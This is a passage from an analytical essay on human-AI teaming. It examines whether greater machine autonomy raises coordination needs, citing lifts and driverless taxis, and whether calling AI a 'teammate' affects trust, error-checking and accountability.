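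### Later tests

*RT4T* describes a second study with the same game, in which twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. As the required order of the blocks became more complicated, the players tried to coordinate more often, and their messages shifted from mainly assigning tasks to mainly reporting progress. About 60% of the messages were of kinds the players could have managed without, such as saying where they had seen a block of a certain colour or that they had just picked one up.

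The study is useful evidence that more interdependence in a task leads to more coordination, and that people volunteer a lot of information when they are free to. But the players didn't become more capable or autonomous, so the study doesn't test whether more autonomy leads to more interdependence, which is the harder part of the argument.

Shah (2011) tested a robot whose software, Chaski, imitated the way good human teams coordinate. Its partners spent 85% less time idle than people who had to command a robot aloud, step by step. This shows that a robot can have considerable autonomy and still fit in well with its partner's work. But the Chaski robot was both more autonomous than the commanded robot and better at coordinating, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Less idle time also may not mean better work. In the blocks game, the agent's idle time fell sharply as its autonomy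 increased, but teams didn't reliably finish sooner.

To separate the effects of autonomy and support for coordination, researchers would need to compare machines with all four combinations of high and low autonomy and high and low support. If Johnson and Vera are right, support for coordination should make a bigger difference when the machine is more autonomous. The blocks experiment didn't include a machine with high autonomy and high support, and Shah's comparison didn't include one with high autonomy and low support.

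Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, used a more realistic task and a larger sample. Each of the 41 participants worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers, and had to classify the soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. Depending on the condition, a drone gave no help, suggested an answer, filled one in for the person to confirm, or decided and let the person change it. The researchers left out any level at which the drones would act without a person in the loop, because they expected people to supervise such systems for the foreseeable future. That choice is sensible for military drones, but it means that the experiment assumes the second step of the argument and can't show what happens to coordination once supervision ends.

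*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teaming, concludes that whether more autonomy is good or bad depends on how people and machines share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether people can stay aware of what is going on. This fits the idea that coordination matters at high levels of autonomy, but doesn't support the stronger claim that the need for coordination keeps rising as autonomy increases.

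### Lifts and washing machines

Some machines have become easier to coordinate with as they have become more automatic. The first passenger lifts had attendants, who closed the gate, controlled the speed and tried to stop level with the floor. Today a passenger presses a button. Someone using an early electric washing machine had to fill it, watch it and feed the wet clothes through a wringer, whereas someone using an automatic one chooses a programme and presses start. Johnson and Vera write that the need for teaming "always arises as the technology matures", but the automatic washing machine doesn't seem to have created any new need for it.

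They might answer that a washing machine has a narrow job. Bradshaw and colleagues say something similar about the thermostat, which needs little from anyone because its task is limited, and they accept that designers can reasonably minimise human involvement in some factory jobs. But this changes the claim. If automation reduces coordination as long as the job stays narrow, then the need for teaming design comes from what people do with the autonomy, particularly giving the machine a wider job, and not from the autonomy itself.

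People often give a more capable system more work. Bradshaw and colleagues cite the "law of stretched systems", proposed by David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, which holds that people exploit any improvement in a system to work harder or faster until the system is again at its limit. Suppose a rescue robot used to need 20 exchanges with its operator for each room, and the pair could search three rooms an hour. An improved robot needs only five exchanges per room. If the pair now searches 20 rooms an hour, the operator goes from 60 exchanges an hour to 100. If they search ten, the total falls to 50. Total coordination increases only if the amount of work grows by a larger factor than the coordination per task shrinks, and the law doesn't predict how much the work will grow.

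Supervision is only one kind of coordination, so it also matters which kind falls. The blocks agent in condition 4 needed no supervision, since its partner could have ignored it for the whole game. The two players were still interdependent, because they had to avoid fetching the same block or standing in the same doorway. Someone who counted only commands would have concluded that the coordination problem had gone away.

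The lift also shows that a machine can need more teaming design even when using it involves less teaming. The attendant drove the lift, but he could also tell passengers which floor they had reached, hold the gate for someone with a trolley, and call for help if the lift got stuck. When he left, engineers had to build in substitutes, including a floor display, sensors that reopen the doors, an alarm with a telephone, and a key switch that lets firefighters take control. A trip in an automatic lift involves less coordination than one with an attendant, but the designers have to provide more of it.

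The washing machine had no attendant. Its user had always coordinated with it directly and now had less to do, so its designers needed to add very little, perhaps a door lock and a sound at the end of the cycle.

### Driverless taxis

Self-driving cars are probably the best test of the argument, because Johnson and Vera used them as an example and the technology has changed a lot since. They reported that, as of 2017, the best company's cars had about one "critical disengagement" every 50,000 miles, where an accident would have followed if the safety driver hadn't taken over. Human drivers had an injury accident roughly once every 1.5 million miles. They concluded that the cars were still ten to a hundred times worse than people. The comparison was rough, since many of the avoided accidents might not have injured anyone. Progress also seemed to have stalled.

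Johnson and Vera contrasted the design strategies of Google and Tesla. Google, whose project became Waymo, decided early to eliminate the driver and treated people as inert passengers. Tesla started with an ordinary car and gradually added assistance, so it had to think about the driver from the beginning. Its owners could adjust how closely the car followed others and influence when it changed lanes. Johnson and Vera thought it significant that Tesla had been selling cars for years while Waymo had no commercial product.

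Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 study, its safety researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared 56.7 million miles of these trips with human driving in the same areas and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo set out to replace the driver and produced a car that drives more safely than people do, which is strong evidence against the view that engineers who aim for full automation always end up having the machine share its main task with a person.

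Remote supervision has also decreased a lot. In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions from cars that can't interpret a situation, but they don't drive. Each car remains in control while it waits for an answer. If the autonomy paradox held here, Waymo would need more people to watch its cars than to drive them.

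The cars still depend on people in other ways. A taxi driver can get out and close a door that a passenger has left open, but a driverless taxi has to stay where it is until someone closes it. In early 2026, Waymo was paying DoorDash couriers to close the doors in a trial in Atlanta. Waymo also had to give passengers ways to stop the car early and to talk to somebody if they feel ill.

Driverless cars can cause more serious problems for emergency crews. A firefighter can tell a human driver to reverse out of a street by waving and shouting. By 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars from Waymo and its then rival Cruise had got in the way of its crews. Waymo's engineers had to provide substitutes for waving and shouting, such as software that detects sirens and a telephone line for emergency services. Emergency crews never chose to work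 with the car and usually have no training in how to direct it, so a design that depends on a skilled operator, like the one Johnson's team used in the hose task, wouldn't help them.

The need for remote staff can also rise suddenly. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the traffic jams while they waited for answers. One assistant for 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary day, when the cars run into trouble at different times, but far too few when traffic lights fail across a whole city at once. Human drivers would not have had to queue for help, because each could decide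 alone.

The second step of the argument therefore holds for driverless taxis, but the work of coordinating with the car is unexpectedly split among several people. The rescue robot's operator sets the goal, deals with exceptions and is responsible for much of what happens. With a driverless taxi, the passenger sets the destination, remote staff or couriers deal with exceptions, and the company is responsible for the results. The car's designers have to provide for people who each coordinate with it briefly and know little about what the others have done.

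### A narrower claim

The washing machine is a counterexample to the original claim as a general rule, and the driverless taxi shows that even in a demanding job, the amount of supervision can fall steeply. A more limited version seems to fit all these cases. Greater autonomy calls for more teaming design in two situations:

- The machine replaces somebody who also coordinated with other people, as the lift attendant and the taxi driver did. Designers then have to provide whatever part of that coordination the job still needs.
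- People use the machine's new abilities to give it wider work, which creates dependencies that weren't there before. The Mars planner is a mild example, since it rearranged whole schedules that people had previously put together themselves.

Where neither applies, more autonomy may leave less to coordinate. The designers of a factory robot that works in a cage can reasonably concentrate on making it reliable.

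This version suggests that breakdowns will often happen in rare situations, because designers will have automated the routine ones, and that there may be nobody present who can improvise a solution. It doesn't predict that people will spend more time coordinating with better machines. In one respect it is easier to use than the original, because before automating a job, a designer can watch the person who does it now and write down everything they do for others that isn't in the job description. For a taxi driver, the list would include closing doors, obeying firefighters and noticing that a passenger is unwell.

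The designers still have to decide how much effort each item deserves. Johnson and Vera ask why anyone would expect a warship with 55 sailors to need less work on teaming than Apple puts into a phone with one user. The question is fair, but the number of users is a poor guide to how much teaming work a system needs. A lift, for example, serves thousands of people a week with a few buttons, an alarm and a firefighter's key.

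## Does the word "teammate" mislead people or weaken human control?

Someone could accept the whole case for teaming design and still think the word "teammate" does harm, because a lift's designers can give passengers everything they need without calling the lift a teammate. Shneiderman fears that the word misleads users about what a machine can do and draws attention away from the people responsible for it. Other critics add that it makes a machine sound like a person, an equal or a partner in command.

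The National Academies committee gave the fullest reply, answering Shneiderman by name. It granted that his arguments have merit but kept the word. It claimed that coordination matters more as machines become more capable, and it gave two other main reasons. First, a person and an AI system can meet the definition of a team, because they can have different, interdependent roles in a job that neither could do alone. Second, the word points engineers to more than thirty years of research on how team members support each other and adapt to change.

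The benefit from that research is less certain than it sounds. The National Academies committee listed, as a gap in the field, the question of whether models of human teams, or of teams of people and animals, are appropriate for teams that include AI. If they aren't, the word "teammate" could lead engineers to copy the wrong things.

### Does a teammate have to resemble a person?

Groom and Nass (2007), in *Can Robots Be Teammates?*, argued that robots lack qualities people require of a teammate, including a humanlike understanding of the shared work, a sense of self and needs of their own. They thought designers should build robots that complement people instead of replicating a human teammate.

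The committee replied that "teammate" does not imply humanness. The military has long worked with birds and non-human mammals. When a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, soldiers, police, trained search dogs and uncrewed aircraft had interdependent roles in the response. People don't expect a dog to search rubble the way a person would, and a dog that did would be less useful. The committee wanted AI systems to specialise in the same way, doing what they do best or what people would rather not do. This is close to what Groom and Nass recommended, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to call the machine.

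Cooke and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument in *From Teams to Teamness*, a paper on the future of team research. Cooke quoted it in the McCarthy exchange to support her suggestion that machine teammates are like members of another species. The idea of "teamness" is that being a team is a matter of degree, so researchers can ask how team-like a group is without first deciding whether it is a team. Joseph Lyons took a similar position in the exchange, saying that machines can be teammates but that many are tools that may at times be "teammate-like".

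The comparison with animals shows that a team can include a member who can't hold a conversation or have a rank, but it is less reassuring about what users will believe. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and a handler learns a particular dog's limits by training with it. A dog never looks or sounds like a human colleague. A language model writes fluent English on almost any subject, so its users get fewer reminders that it is very different from a person. The committee doubted that natural language was the best medium for these teams, since people and animals manage with signals and pilots often use short codes. However, the most widely used AI systems now work mainly through conversation.

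The committee agreed with Shneiderman that designers shouldn't encourage the confusion. It said that giving AI systems humanlike features is misleading because AI differs from people in many ways. It also noted that people tend to treat many kinds of machines, including cars and robot vacuum cleaners, as if they were human. Stephanie Tulk Jesso, who studies how people perceive machines, pointed out in the forum that just giving a self-driving car a human name and voice can increase people's trust in its competence. She also worried, without offering evidence, that adding humanlike agents to a team, even for a single interaction, might lead people to treat their human teammates unfairly or rudely.

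Some of the teaming literature makes the committee's position harder to defend. The committee quotes a widely cited definition of "teammate-likeness" by Kevin Wynne and Lyons, in which a machine is teammate-like to the extent that its operator sees it as altruistic, benevolent, interdependent, emotive, communicative and synchronised. Interdependence is part of the committee's definition of a team, but altruism and emotion are not. A researcher who uses Wynne and Lyons's definition to measure whether people see a machine as a teammate is partly measuring whether they see it as a kind person.

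In a later exchange in the same forum, cognitive psychologist Alan McFarland asked whether agents that could set their own goals would need personhood and rights, since treating them only as something of value to people would resemble slavery. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools vs. Teammates Discussion*, replied that even researchers who think of agents as teammates generally mean it as a design metaphor, which they use to work out which abilities would let a machine "fake" teamwork skills. McFarland was thinking of much more advanced agents, so the word "teammate" alone didn't prompt his question. Still, a metaphor that engineers use to choose features can sound to other people like a claim about what the machine is.

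The committee is right that a team member needn't resemble a person, but it can't control how people understand the word. Christopher Miller considered this a reason to allow it. He argued that users regularly treat complex machines as teammates whatever researchers advise, so designers should understand how they do it. That is a good argument for researchers to study the habit, but a weaker one for companies to encourage it.

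### Are teammates equals?

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to "collaboration" and "co-worker" as well as to "teammate". They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentions and moral responsibility. A machine may have a lot of freedom in how it pursues a goal, but people always choose the goal, and they may not be the people who work with the machine. An employee's AI "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer, whose interests can differ from the employee's.

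Cooke's definition of a team answers the point about status, because it doesn't require members to have the same rank. A surgical team may include a senior surgeon and a student, and calling them a team doesn't lead people to think they are equals. The committee explicitly rejected the idea that people and AI systems on a team are equivalent in agency, ability, responsibility or authority. Evans and her co-authors could reply that the student, unlike the machine, is a moral agent. But they would then be using "team" more strictly than team researchers do, and it is hard to see how evidence could decide between the two usages.

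The point about ownership is more substantial, because a machine could meet every condition in Cooke's definition while serving someone other than the person beside it. The ten challenges require a machine to notice when its partner is overloaded or confused. A human colleague who notices this might help without telling the manager, but an AI system that helps just as much might also keep a record that the employer can read. The comparison with animals doesn't address this problem, because a search dog can't report on its handler to an employer. A user who thinks of the machine as a teammate may be less likely to ask whom it serves. Whatever its makers call such a system, its users need to know who sets its goals and who can see what it learns about them.

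### Does a team share command?

Shneiderman prefers "supertool" partly because it makes clear that the user is in control. The committee answers that "control structure is independent of the team concept." One member of an aircrew may fly while another navigates, and the pilot may also be in command and make the final decisions. The committee treats task and authority as two separate ways in which team members can differ. Karen Panetta of Tufts University seems to agree. She told Communications of the ACM that it is essential for people to partner with AI, but she also expects them to stay involved in its decisions.

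Wei Xu of Zhejiang University tried to bring the two camps together. He had worked with Shneiderman to promote human-centred AI, and he told the forum that an AI teammate needn't be a leader. *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (Xu and Gao, 2024) describes a person and an AI system as two "cognitive agents" that form one joint system. Each perceives the situation, interprets it and predicts what will happen next, and the system's performance depends on how well they work together. People lead the team and have ultimate authority.

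Shneiderman could accept the last part, but probably not all the details. For cars that still need a human driver some of the time, Xu and Gao recommend "shared responsibilities" between driver and vehicle. They also encourage designers to mimic mature human teamwork, whereas the committee thought teams of people and animals might be the better model. The framework is clear about who has the final say but less clear about who is responsible for a crash that happens while the car is driving. Xu described the article as an attempt and wasn't sure it would work.

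The committee is right on the narrow question. Human teams have captains, so a team of people and machines can have one too. US defence policy requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calling a weapon a teammate wouldn't change that.

But a person can be formally in charge of an AI system and still lack meaningful control over it. The committee cites a NATO working group that listed what such control requires: freedom to choose, the ability to affect what the system does, enough time to do so, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. At some border crossings, for example, software compares a traveller's face with a passport photo and an officer approves or vetoes the result. Such software can now match faces more accurately than people can, so an officer who overrules it will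 often be wrong, while one who always approves it has no real influence. The officer has this problem whether the software is a teammate or a tool.

The word "teammate" could still weaken human control if it leads the people in charge to act as if they weren't in charge. Experiments might show whether it has this effect, which can't be settled by defining terms.

### Does the word promise too much?

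The committee accepted much of Shneiderman's worry about false expectations. It wrote that the AI systems of the time "fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate". Endsley made the same point in the 2023 McCarthy exchange, saying that very little AI acted like a teammate. She also shared her discussion with Shneiderman on the subject, which he had sent to readers of his weekly email on human-centred AI. By her account, he still firmly believed that AI can only be a tool.

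The committee gave the example of an experiment in which a software agent joined two people in controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in a restricted form of English, but it didn't anticipate what the others needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work. The people gradually adapted to the agent's behaviour, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The committee thought an AI system would need a very deep model of its human teammates, including how they vary from day to day, to coordinate as well as a good basketball team. It called this goal probably optimistic.

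The committee nevertheless saw value in spelling out what an effective teammate does and trying to build AI that can do it. This is a sensible defence of the word as a research goal, but it doesn't justify using the word for a product that hasn't reached that goal. According to *What's in a Name?*, companies including Google and Asana have already introduced AI "teammates". Their customers may reasonably take the name as a promise about what the product can do now.

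A better word is hard to find. Bruni and colleagues, who build human-machine systems, consider the choice between "tool" and "teammate" unproductive because it ignores the characteristics of real systems. They propose "sidekick", but Shneiderman had already listed "sidekick", "buddy" and "assistant" among the words that might leave users disappointed.

Stephen Gilbert of Iowa State University suggested in the forum that the label matters less than whether people have an accurate idea of what the machine can do. For example, if he introduces his uncle and explains that a stroke has left him able to understand speech but sometimes unable to find a word, the listener will wait patiently for an answer. The word "uncle" alone wouldn't tell the listener to do that. Gilbert wanted interfaces to show an agent's current plans, assumptions and reasoning, so that people can roughly predict what it will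 do and how uncertain it is. He also noted that a software update may change an agent's abilities and leave the user's idea of it out of date.

Shneiderman's objection is therefore strongest when users are given only a label. After weeks of training, a rescue robot's operator will know that the robot misreads loose slabs, but an office worker who gets an email introducing a new AI teammate knows little about the system beyond that word.

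### Who gets the blame?

The committee shares Shneiderman's concern about responsibility and gives it as one reason for keeping a human in charge. It says that people are legally and morally accountable for what they do and machines aren't. But it also says that an AI system can join a team if it "takes on roles and responsibilities", which could easily confuse people. In team research, a responsibility is a job that a member has, such as navigating, but in everyday speech the person with the responsibility is also accountable if the job goes wrong.

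Some recent critics think this confusion is already doing damage. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), an article republished by the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR), warns that AI agents in medicine, war and government will become convenient scapegoats for bad human decisions. Kropp, a consultant who helped run an experiment on AI "employees", told Fortune (2026) that AI can't be accountable because nobody can hire it, fire it or give it a performance review, so a person has to be responsible for the process.

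The committee would agree with Kropp, so the dispute is about cause and effect. Miller observed that when he hits his thumb with a hammer, he blames himself, but when a computer or robot does something harmful, he is more likely to blame the machine. If he is right, people will shift some blame to any machine that acts in complex ways on its own, including a supertool. To find out how much the label adds, researchers have to change the label and keep the machine the same.

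### Experiments on the label

In *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human-Machine Teaming with Autonomous Agents*, Walliser and colleagues (2019) paired people with either a human or an autonomous agent and led them to regard that partner as a teammate or a tool. Participants who thought of the partner as a teammate felt better about the work and behaved more like a team, but they didn't perform better.

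In a second experiment, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting. This improved performance as well as feelings and behaviour. The result is encouraging for teaming design, but it doesn't show that the word "teammate" helps, because agreeing on who does what is useful in itself. Shneiderman could also recommend that people plan how to use a tool before they start.

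In a more recent experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work with a commercially available language model on an interdependent task in real time. They presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate. People who had a "teammate" trusted it significantly more and wrote to it in more positive terms. Their earlier experience with AI still influenced what they thought of it, so the label didn't replace what they already believed.

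Flathmann and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in how people perceive and interact with AI, but whether more trust is an improvement depends on how reliable the model is. More trust stops people from wasting a good model's help, but it also leads them to miss a poor model's mistakes. People in the teammate condition also thought the model performed well, but that doesn't show that they and the model did better work together.

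Some of the same researchers had earlier found a disadvantage. *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) examined how people react to a description of an AI teammate before they work with it. *What's in a Name?* cites this work as evidence that the word "teammate" can make people uncomfortable, possibly because they feel threatened or fear for their jobs. Participants in the 2025 experiment talked with the AI, which may partly explain the difference, since a helpful conversation might reassure someone who would worry if they were only told about a new AI teammate.

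Sometimes the label has no detectable effect. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and Zimber asked people to imagine a day's work in recruitment or science with support from an AI system. Their analysis covers about 150 people who read a description of the AI as either a tool or a teammate. They then rated it from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average rating was 28 in the tool group and 31 in the teammate group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups also agreed strongly with statements describing the AI as a tool.

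Participants who did see the AI as a teammate felt a stronger sense of belonging to a team with it. But the correlation between these two measures was 0.80, so high that Hoffmann and colleagues wondered whether both measured the same thing. The descriptions may also have been too similar. For example, the teammate version covered interdependence and communication but left out emotion.

*What's in a Name?* tested the committee's claim that "teammate" doesn't imply humanness more directly. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson asked 505 students to imagine a new AI system joining their team, described to some as a tool and to others as a teammate. Students who read "teammate" attributed more agency to the AI, such as the ability to plan and set goals, and more conscious experience, including feelings. So for these students, the word did suggest something more like a person.

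The word "teammate" both raised and lowered students' acceptance of the AI. It helped through perceived agency, since students who saw more agency in the AI expected it to be more useful and easier to deal with, and were more willing to interact with it. But once the researchers accounted for these impressions of a mind, the word lowered all three measures. For willingness to interact, they estimated a gain of 0.13 points through perceived agency and a remaining loss of 0.35. The two effects partly cancelled out, and a simple comparison of the labels showed no significant difference on two of the three measures.

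This result needs caution because dividing it into a gain and a loss rests on assumptions about what caused what. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign how much agency each student would see in the AI. The loss also didn't appear consistently in their other studies. In one of these, 485 students read about a newcomer called either a "teammate" or a "support", which was an AI for some and a human for others. The AI "teammate" scored 4.68 out of 7 for agency and the AI "support" 4.35, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label made no difference to how much of a mind the students saw in human newcomers. The researchers suggest "support" or "assistant" as a compromise for today's systems.

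They also surveyed 751 employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who regarded it as a teammate tended to see more of a mind in it, and those who saw more of a mind in it tended to find it more useful and trust it more. But these employees had formed their opinions through use, and perhaps the ones with the most helpful systems were the most inclined to think of them as teammates. An employer can't produce the same opinion by announcing that the software is part of the team. Harris-Watson said in Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026) that research hasn't yet shown any benefit from calling AI a teammate.

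### AI on the organisation chart

None of these experiments measured whether people still check the machine's work, which matters most for the objections about control and blame. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group measured this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a paper from July 2026. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, they surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance and then ran a randomised experiment. Of the managers surveyed, 23% worked for organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

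All the managers reviewed the same documents, which contained deliberate errors. According to SUCCESS, one group believed the documents were produced by an unnamed AI tool, another by a human colleague named Alex, and the third by an AI team member named Alex-3. The researchers considered 813 of the responses reliable.

Across all the managers, the label made little difference. But among those whose organisations already had AI on the organisation chart, managers who believed an AI employee had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who believed an AI tool had. They were also 44% more likely to ask for someone else to review the work, and they held the AI more accountable and themselves less so. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports one manager's account of an agent at work that colleagues call Kevin. When something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin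 make a mistake?"

This is the best evidence so far for Shneiderman's position, because it covers what people did as well as what they felt. However, if the same 23% applies to the reliable responses, the affected subgroup had about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each description, which is a small sample for a precise figure. The descriptions were also randomly assigned but the managers' employers were not, and organisations that list AI as staff may differ in other ways, such as using AI more heavily or having more reliable systems. So the experiment can show that the label affected these managers, but not that it affected them because their organisation charts include AI.

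The label in this experiment, "employee", was also stronger than "teammate". An employee has a name, a job and a place in a hierarchy, which together suggest that somebody has already decided it can be trusted with the work. The committee had defended "teammate" as a word for interdependent roles and had advised against making AI seem human, so it could fairly say that Alex-3 is what it warned against.

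The managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. If "employee" had made them treat the AI like a person, they should have checked its work more closely than the tool's. Perhaps they gave the AI an employee's share of the responsibility but kept assuming, as people often do with software, that its output was probably correct. Requesting another review might catch errors the manager missed, but it takes up a second person's time, and ISPR points out that this defeats the purpose of using the AI to save time.

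The results also fit well with the experiment on 778 people, although that experiment seemed to favour the word. If "teammate" makes people trust an AI more, they may also check its work less, which does harm when the work contains errors, as these documents did. Companies also seem to gain little from the label. They often put AI on the chart to make employees more willing to use it, but Fortune reports that the label did not have that effect.

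Designers can use the theory of joint activity without calling their product a "teammate." Klein and his co-authors wrote about team players for other engineers, and a pilot doesn't need to know the term to benefit from a flight computer that keeps the altitude limits. Companies that want to keep an agent's name could try listing it on the org chart next to the person who answers for its work, who would then have to explain why they hadn't caught its mistakes. The experiment with Alex-3 didn't test this arrangement, so nobody knows yet whether it would restore careful checking.

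## Do human-machine teams perform better?

Whether designing a machine for teamwork improves results is a separate question from whether to call it a "teammate." Some performance studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, which tests the effect of having AI. Others give a machine a place on a team, which tests whether it can do a team member's job. To test whether designing for teamwork helps, researchers have to change how well a machine coordinates with people while keeping its other abilities the same.

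### A software pilot

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested a software pilot in a crew of three that flew a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photographed ground targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about each target, including any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot flies the aircraft and agrees on speed and altitude with the photographer, who takes the photo and tells the other two whether it is good enough to move on. They communicate only by text chat. Each of them needs information from another before the aircraft reaches the target, so a crew of competent individuals can still do badly.

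Chris Myers and others at the Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot as a model of human thinking, with a vocabulary of 58,000 words. They meant it to be a full member of the crew, unlike an autopilot, which the other two members would supervise.

The experiment put 70 students in 30 crews, with ten crews in each of three conditions. Students always filled the roles of navigator and photographer. The pilot was either the software, another student, or a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, starting each with 1,000 points and losing some according to how the mission went.

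| Average result | Software pilot | Student pilot | Scripted expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

The researchers expected the crews with the software pilot to do worst, but those crews had slightly higher mission scores than the all-student crews. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cooke and colleagues concluded that the two performed equally well, but ten crews per condition are too few to establish that. The crews with the software pilot were significantly less efficient at photographing targets, and the software pilot's own score was well below the student pilots'. So the evidence that this machine could do a team member's job is mixed.

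In 120 trial runs with simple programs in the other two roles, the software averaged 889 points, more than the student pilots scored. With people as partners, it averaged 608. Cooke and colleagues had predicted that it would do better independently than as a team player. A few very bad missions may explain part of the drop, since the software's scores varied about three times as much as the students'.

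The National Academies committee cited this software agent as an example of a poor teammate because it didn't anticipate what its partners needed to know and they gradually adopted its habits. For example, a navigator who hears from the pilot only after asking may also stop volunteering information to the photographer.

The message counts mostly fit this account. Crews with the software pilot averaged about 15 general status updates, compared with 19 in the all-student crews and 26 in crews with the expert, and they had to repeat requests more often. In the all-student crews, questions about what others were doing fell by about half over the five missions (from 14.2 to 7.4), probably because people learned to share information before anyone asked. In the software crews, these questions started low and stayed between five and six, so it is hard to tell whether the lack of change reflects poor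 coordination or people seeing little point in asking.

Some of the difference in how people communicate with a software pilot may also come from knowing that it is software. In an earlier experiment, Cooke's group told half the crews that their human pilot was a machine, and the other two members of those crews gave more suggestions.

The software pilot stopped interacting with its partners in four of its 50 missions, even when they sent it clear and timely messages. The researchers treated these as technical faults and replaced the scores with statistical estimates. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how the software coordinates when it works. But a real crew would have had to finish the mission, and the first of the ten challenges is for a machine to signal when it can no longer take part.

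People also had to do much of the adapting. The researchers gave them model messages to use with the software, written in full sentences and with every detail about a target in a single message. They also warned people that the pilot probably wouldn't recognise "haere" as a misspelling of a waypoint called H-area. This is the reverse of the tenth challenge, which is for agents to conform to people's needs. Today's language models would have little trouble with the misspelling, so that part of the result is out of date. But a pilot that understands every message may still not realise that the photographer needs to know about a change of speed two minutes from now.

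The crews with the expert pilot come closest to a test of teaming design, because the script changed how one member exchanged information with the others. These crews scored about 150 points more than the all-student crews, and only their mission scores improved significantly with practice. They were also much more likely to deal successfully with surprises, such as a new target added to the mission. According to the National Academies committee, similar coaching improved teamwork in mock medical resuscitations.

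The committee attributes the coaching in the aircraft study to a synthetic teammate, but the pilot who did it was a human experimenter. This expert also flew better than the students, so the coaching script may not explain the whole result. A program could probably follow much of the same script. If the researchers had also tested the software pilot with the script, they could have measured the effect of better coordination while flying skill stayed the same.

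### A win in a robotics contest

The most impressive result for coactive design comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, for which 26 teams qualified. DARPA's *Members of Top Nine Software Teams Move Forward* (2013) gives the official standings. The Florida team that used the method came first with 52 points, and Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39. In December 2013, DARPA held a second round in which physical robots had to complete eight tasks, such as climbing an industrial ladder and cutting through a wall (DARPA, 2013).

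| Team | Simulated robots, June 2013 (out of 60) | Physical robots, December 2013 (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | 52 | 20 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 11 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 16 |
| TRACLabs | 30 | 11 |
| SCHAFT | Not listed | 27 |

In June, the Florida team lost very little of its bandwidth score by relying on the operator's help. It scored 95 for bandwidth saved, compared with 99 for the runner-up and 76 for the lowest of the top nine. Its robot fell 12 times, as did the runner-up's. The winners therefore seem to have had trouble too, but they still scored a third more points than the runner-up, which fits Johnson and colleagues' explanation that their system was good at recovering.

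Johnson and colleagues call the contest an excellent evaluation of approaches to designing human-machine systems, but it compared whole teams, which also differed in software, experience and operators. For example, the Florida team had worked hard on its walking software, and reliable walking would have helped it with almost any interface. Other teams may have built similar interfaces without using the method.

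The Florida team may have won because it was more skilled, whatever method it used. The 26 teams weren't equally good to begin with, and a laboratory that can invent a new design method is probably better than most at building robots. If the teams had been equally good, one using a worthless method would have won about one time in 26, so the win would be fairly good evidence that something set the Florida team apart. DARPA's standings confirm the score, but the only evidence connecting it to coactive design comes from people who invented the method and belonged to the winning team.

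The later rounds make luck a less likely explanation. Seven teams went on to the December trials with the same model of robot, the Atlas, and the Florida team scored highest among them. This is a fairer comparison than the overall ranking, because SCHAFT, the Japanese company that won, had its own robot. In the 2015 final, the Florida team came second to KAIST, a South Korean university. The team's three strong results clearly show that it is good at building robot systems, but they don't show how much of its success is due to the method.

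### A team with no people

In *Who/What is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) varied team membership in a different simulation and found that teams with no people performed best. Each team of three managed emergencies in a fictional city, with one player in charge of the police, one of the fire service and one of hazardous materials. A tanker collision, for example, needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Many emergencies also required the vehicles to arrive in a certain order.

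The researchers compared four kinds of team, with ten teams of each kind: three people, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and three AIs. The AI-only teams scored highest. The two kinds of mixed team scored about the same, and both scored higher than the all-human teams.

This was largely a contest between an expert and beginners. The AI had practiced for 200,000 rounds in a copy of the simulation, while the people were online workers who read instructions, watched short videos and then played for 25 minutes. The ten AI-only teams were also all the same trained model, which the researchers ran ten times.

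The AI-only teams still had to coordinate, because a tanker collision needed three services whoever controlled them. The researchers had trained a single model to play all three roles at once, so the AI players had in effect practised together from the start. A person who joined them had no such practice, and the AI couldn't send messages to make up for it.

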